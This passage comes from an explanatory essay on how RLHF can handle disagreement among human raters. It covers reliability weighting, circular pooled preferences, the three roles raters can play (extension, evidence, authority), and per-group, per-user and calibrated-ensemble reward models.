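Here σ″ is the second derivative of σ, which describes how the curve bends. In the example, A wins 54% of comparisons, while the uncorrected formula predicts 40% and the corrected one predicts 61%. The correction overshoots because it is an approximation that is most accurate when people differ only a little. It still shows how an answer can win most comparisons despite having the lower average reward.

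Exact learning is possible if every group labels every pair, but it can mean discarding most of the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than for B are e raised to the sum of the raters' reward gaps. For the ten raters, the sum is 6 × 2 − 4 × 4 = −4, so unanimous votes favour B, which has the higher average reward, by 55 to 1. But the ten would be unanimous only about three times in a million. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any DPO-like loss that is certain to find the best policy given unlimited data must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree.

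The suggested alternative is to learn a separate reward for each group and average the rewards. This uses all the labels but requires more training. In a test with three simulated groups who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, the version based on unanimous votes raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. To achieve this gain, it had to draw labels repeatedly for each pair until the groups agreed.

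All these results assume that every rater's choices are equally noisy. If β_k can differ between raters, we can infer only the product of β_k and the gap from their choices, so the four may value B just 2 points higher, with β = 2. The average gap is then 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4, which makes A the better answer. Two developers who know who gave each label can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same labels if one interprets steadier choices as greater reliability and the other interprets them as stronger feeling.

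Pooling consistent raters can also produce circular preferences, which no single reward can represent. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Dong, Yu and Poupart discuss pooled preferences in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. Three people who rank the answers XYZ, YZX and ZXY would produce this result. To fit it, a reward would have to fall by log 2, or 0.69, at each step from X to Y to Z and back to X, yet end at the value where it started. A reliability parameter doesn't help, since reversing the order XYZ gives ZYX, which is nobody's ranking. Dong and colleagues also show that a reward model that draws finer distinctions between answers can expose more cycles, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily remove the conflict.

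### Three roles for raters

Whether to correct the four raters depends on what the developer hired them to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, raters apply the developers' own judgment to cases the developers don't have time to examine. In the evidence role, they help developers find out a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority role, they have a right to help decide how the system behaves, like a small legislature for the public.

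InstructGPT is an example of extension. OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it used 75% agreement with those researchers as a soft cut-off when selecting raters. A rater who kept choosing the opposite of what the researchers wanted was failing at the job, and reversing that rater's labels would not have wronged anyone. Coyne sees a 2022 Anthropic project as closer to evidence, because Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

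Coyne recommends a role for each of four kinds of question. The last column applies this to reliability weights.

| Question | Recommended role | Should raters' weights depend on reliability? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about facts | Yes, preferably with test questions |
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension | Yes, measured against the developers' choices |
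| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a song? | Evidence about a community's views | Only to discount inattentive raters |
| Should the chatbot take a stance on a political controversy? | Authority | No, apart from excluding fraud |

When developers want to know a community's views, they are measuring the division of opinion itself. If 40% of people find a word offensive, a model that rates the word as almost certainly harmless is wrong. The one exception is when raters predict what others would find offensive. Some may predict better than others, and developers can weight their predictions by accuracy.

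When raters' judgments count because the raters have authority, weighting them by reliability defeats the purpose, because a legislature that reverses its minority's votes cannot claim to represent anyone. But an ordinary team of contractors has little authority. Coyne argues that to have it, raters must be a random or representative sample of the public, and developers must agree to be bound by their decisions. If the ten raters in the example meet neither condition, the majority of six has no more right to settle the question than the other four.

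Coyne also warns against claiming one role while using the methods of another. For example, a company might announce that the public had decided how its chatbot handles politics, even though its software had discounted everyone who disagreed with the majority. The public would then appear responsible for a decision that the company had largely made itself.

A single comparison often mixes several roles. Choosing the better medical answer, for example, may involve judging its dosage, its tone and its position on a disputed treatment. Coyne therefore recommends collecting judgments on each aspect separately and handling each in its own way. This takes more work, and somebody still has to decide how much each aspect counts, but pooling the judgments into one reward also sets those weights, without anyone examining them.

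### When one standard should apply

A trained system should not reproduce every disagreement among its raters. If six raters approve an answer that gives an outdated maximum dose for a medicine, and four pharmacists reject it, a chatbot that reproduced this split would endanger patients by giving 60% of them the outdated figure. In this case it is right to use a model that identifies the reliable raters, provided that test questions or a trusted rater keep it from adopting the majority's error.

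A written standard can settle a question in a similar way. If a company's rules forbid personal financial advice, a rater who rewards such advice because it seems useful has misapplied the rule. The rater may have a good argument against the rule, but a label is a poor way to make it. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products respond, and that extension leaves them clearly responsible for any harm. Shirali and colleagues accept that one policy for everyone may be preferable when a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

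This defence is weaker when the standard is unclear. OpenAI instructed raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether a rater should apply company policy, public opinion or their own conscience. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters often agree so little. If so, reliability weights would penalise raters for interpreting unclear instructions differently from most of their colleagues.

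*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places labelling tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity. At the objective end, developers can usually resolve disagreement by correcting mistakes or clarifying the task. At the subjective end, raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Before fitting a rater model, developers can therefore clarify the rule, show raters the relevant facts, and ask again. The six who accepted the outdated dose should change their minds when they see the current guideline, but the raters who disagree about the chatbot's role in moral questions probably won't change theirs.

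### Keeping more than one reward

When disagreement persists for good reasons, developers can learn several rewards, for example one for each group. The model by Ivey and colleagues assumes a separate right answer for each group and estimates how often each rater departs from their own group's answer. In the example, it could rate all ten raters as reliable, but it could also detect if one of the four were careless. The model requires each rater's group as input, and small groups need many labels. In simulations, five labels per item recovered the opinions of a group that made up 30% of raters with 92% accuracy, while a group that made up 10% needed more than 15.

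Grouping raters by demographic traits doesn't always capture how they disagree. When Ivey and colleagues grouped raters this way in real data, language models trained on the group labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on ordinary combined labels. The two kinds of model did not differ significantly in predicting offensiveness ratings.

Another approach is to learn a reward for each person. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a network to turn a few of a user's comparisons into a short numerical description of that user's tastes, with a measure of uncertainty. The reward model takes this description as an extra input, so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another. On language tasks with conflicting preferences, the method predicted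 users' choices 10% to 25% better than earlier methods. Because comparisons don't reveal the scale of a person's reward, they also had to keep the scales similar across users.

Personal rewards let a chatbot give one user a balanced overview and another a firm position. They are less useful when one decision applies to everyone, and they can reinforce what people already believe. They may also reflect habits rather than preferences. For example, if a hurried user tends to pick the longer answer, the personal reward will favour length.

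Developers can also learn a distribution over rewards without knowing who gave which label. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models whose weighted votes split in the same proportions as the raters' votes. For the question about meat, models with 60% of the total weight would prefer A and models with 40% would prefer B. The developer trains a separate policy on each reward model and can then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or draw one at random according to the weights.

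Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for a given average squared error grows no faster than one divided by that error, so a few can be enough. But many different populations could have produced the same proportions, so the models need not correspond to real groups of people. The method also treats every vote as a real preference. If two of the four votes for B were careless clicks, the reward models would still give B 40%.
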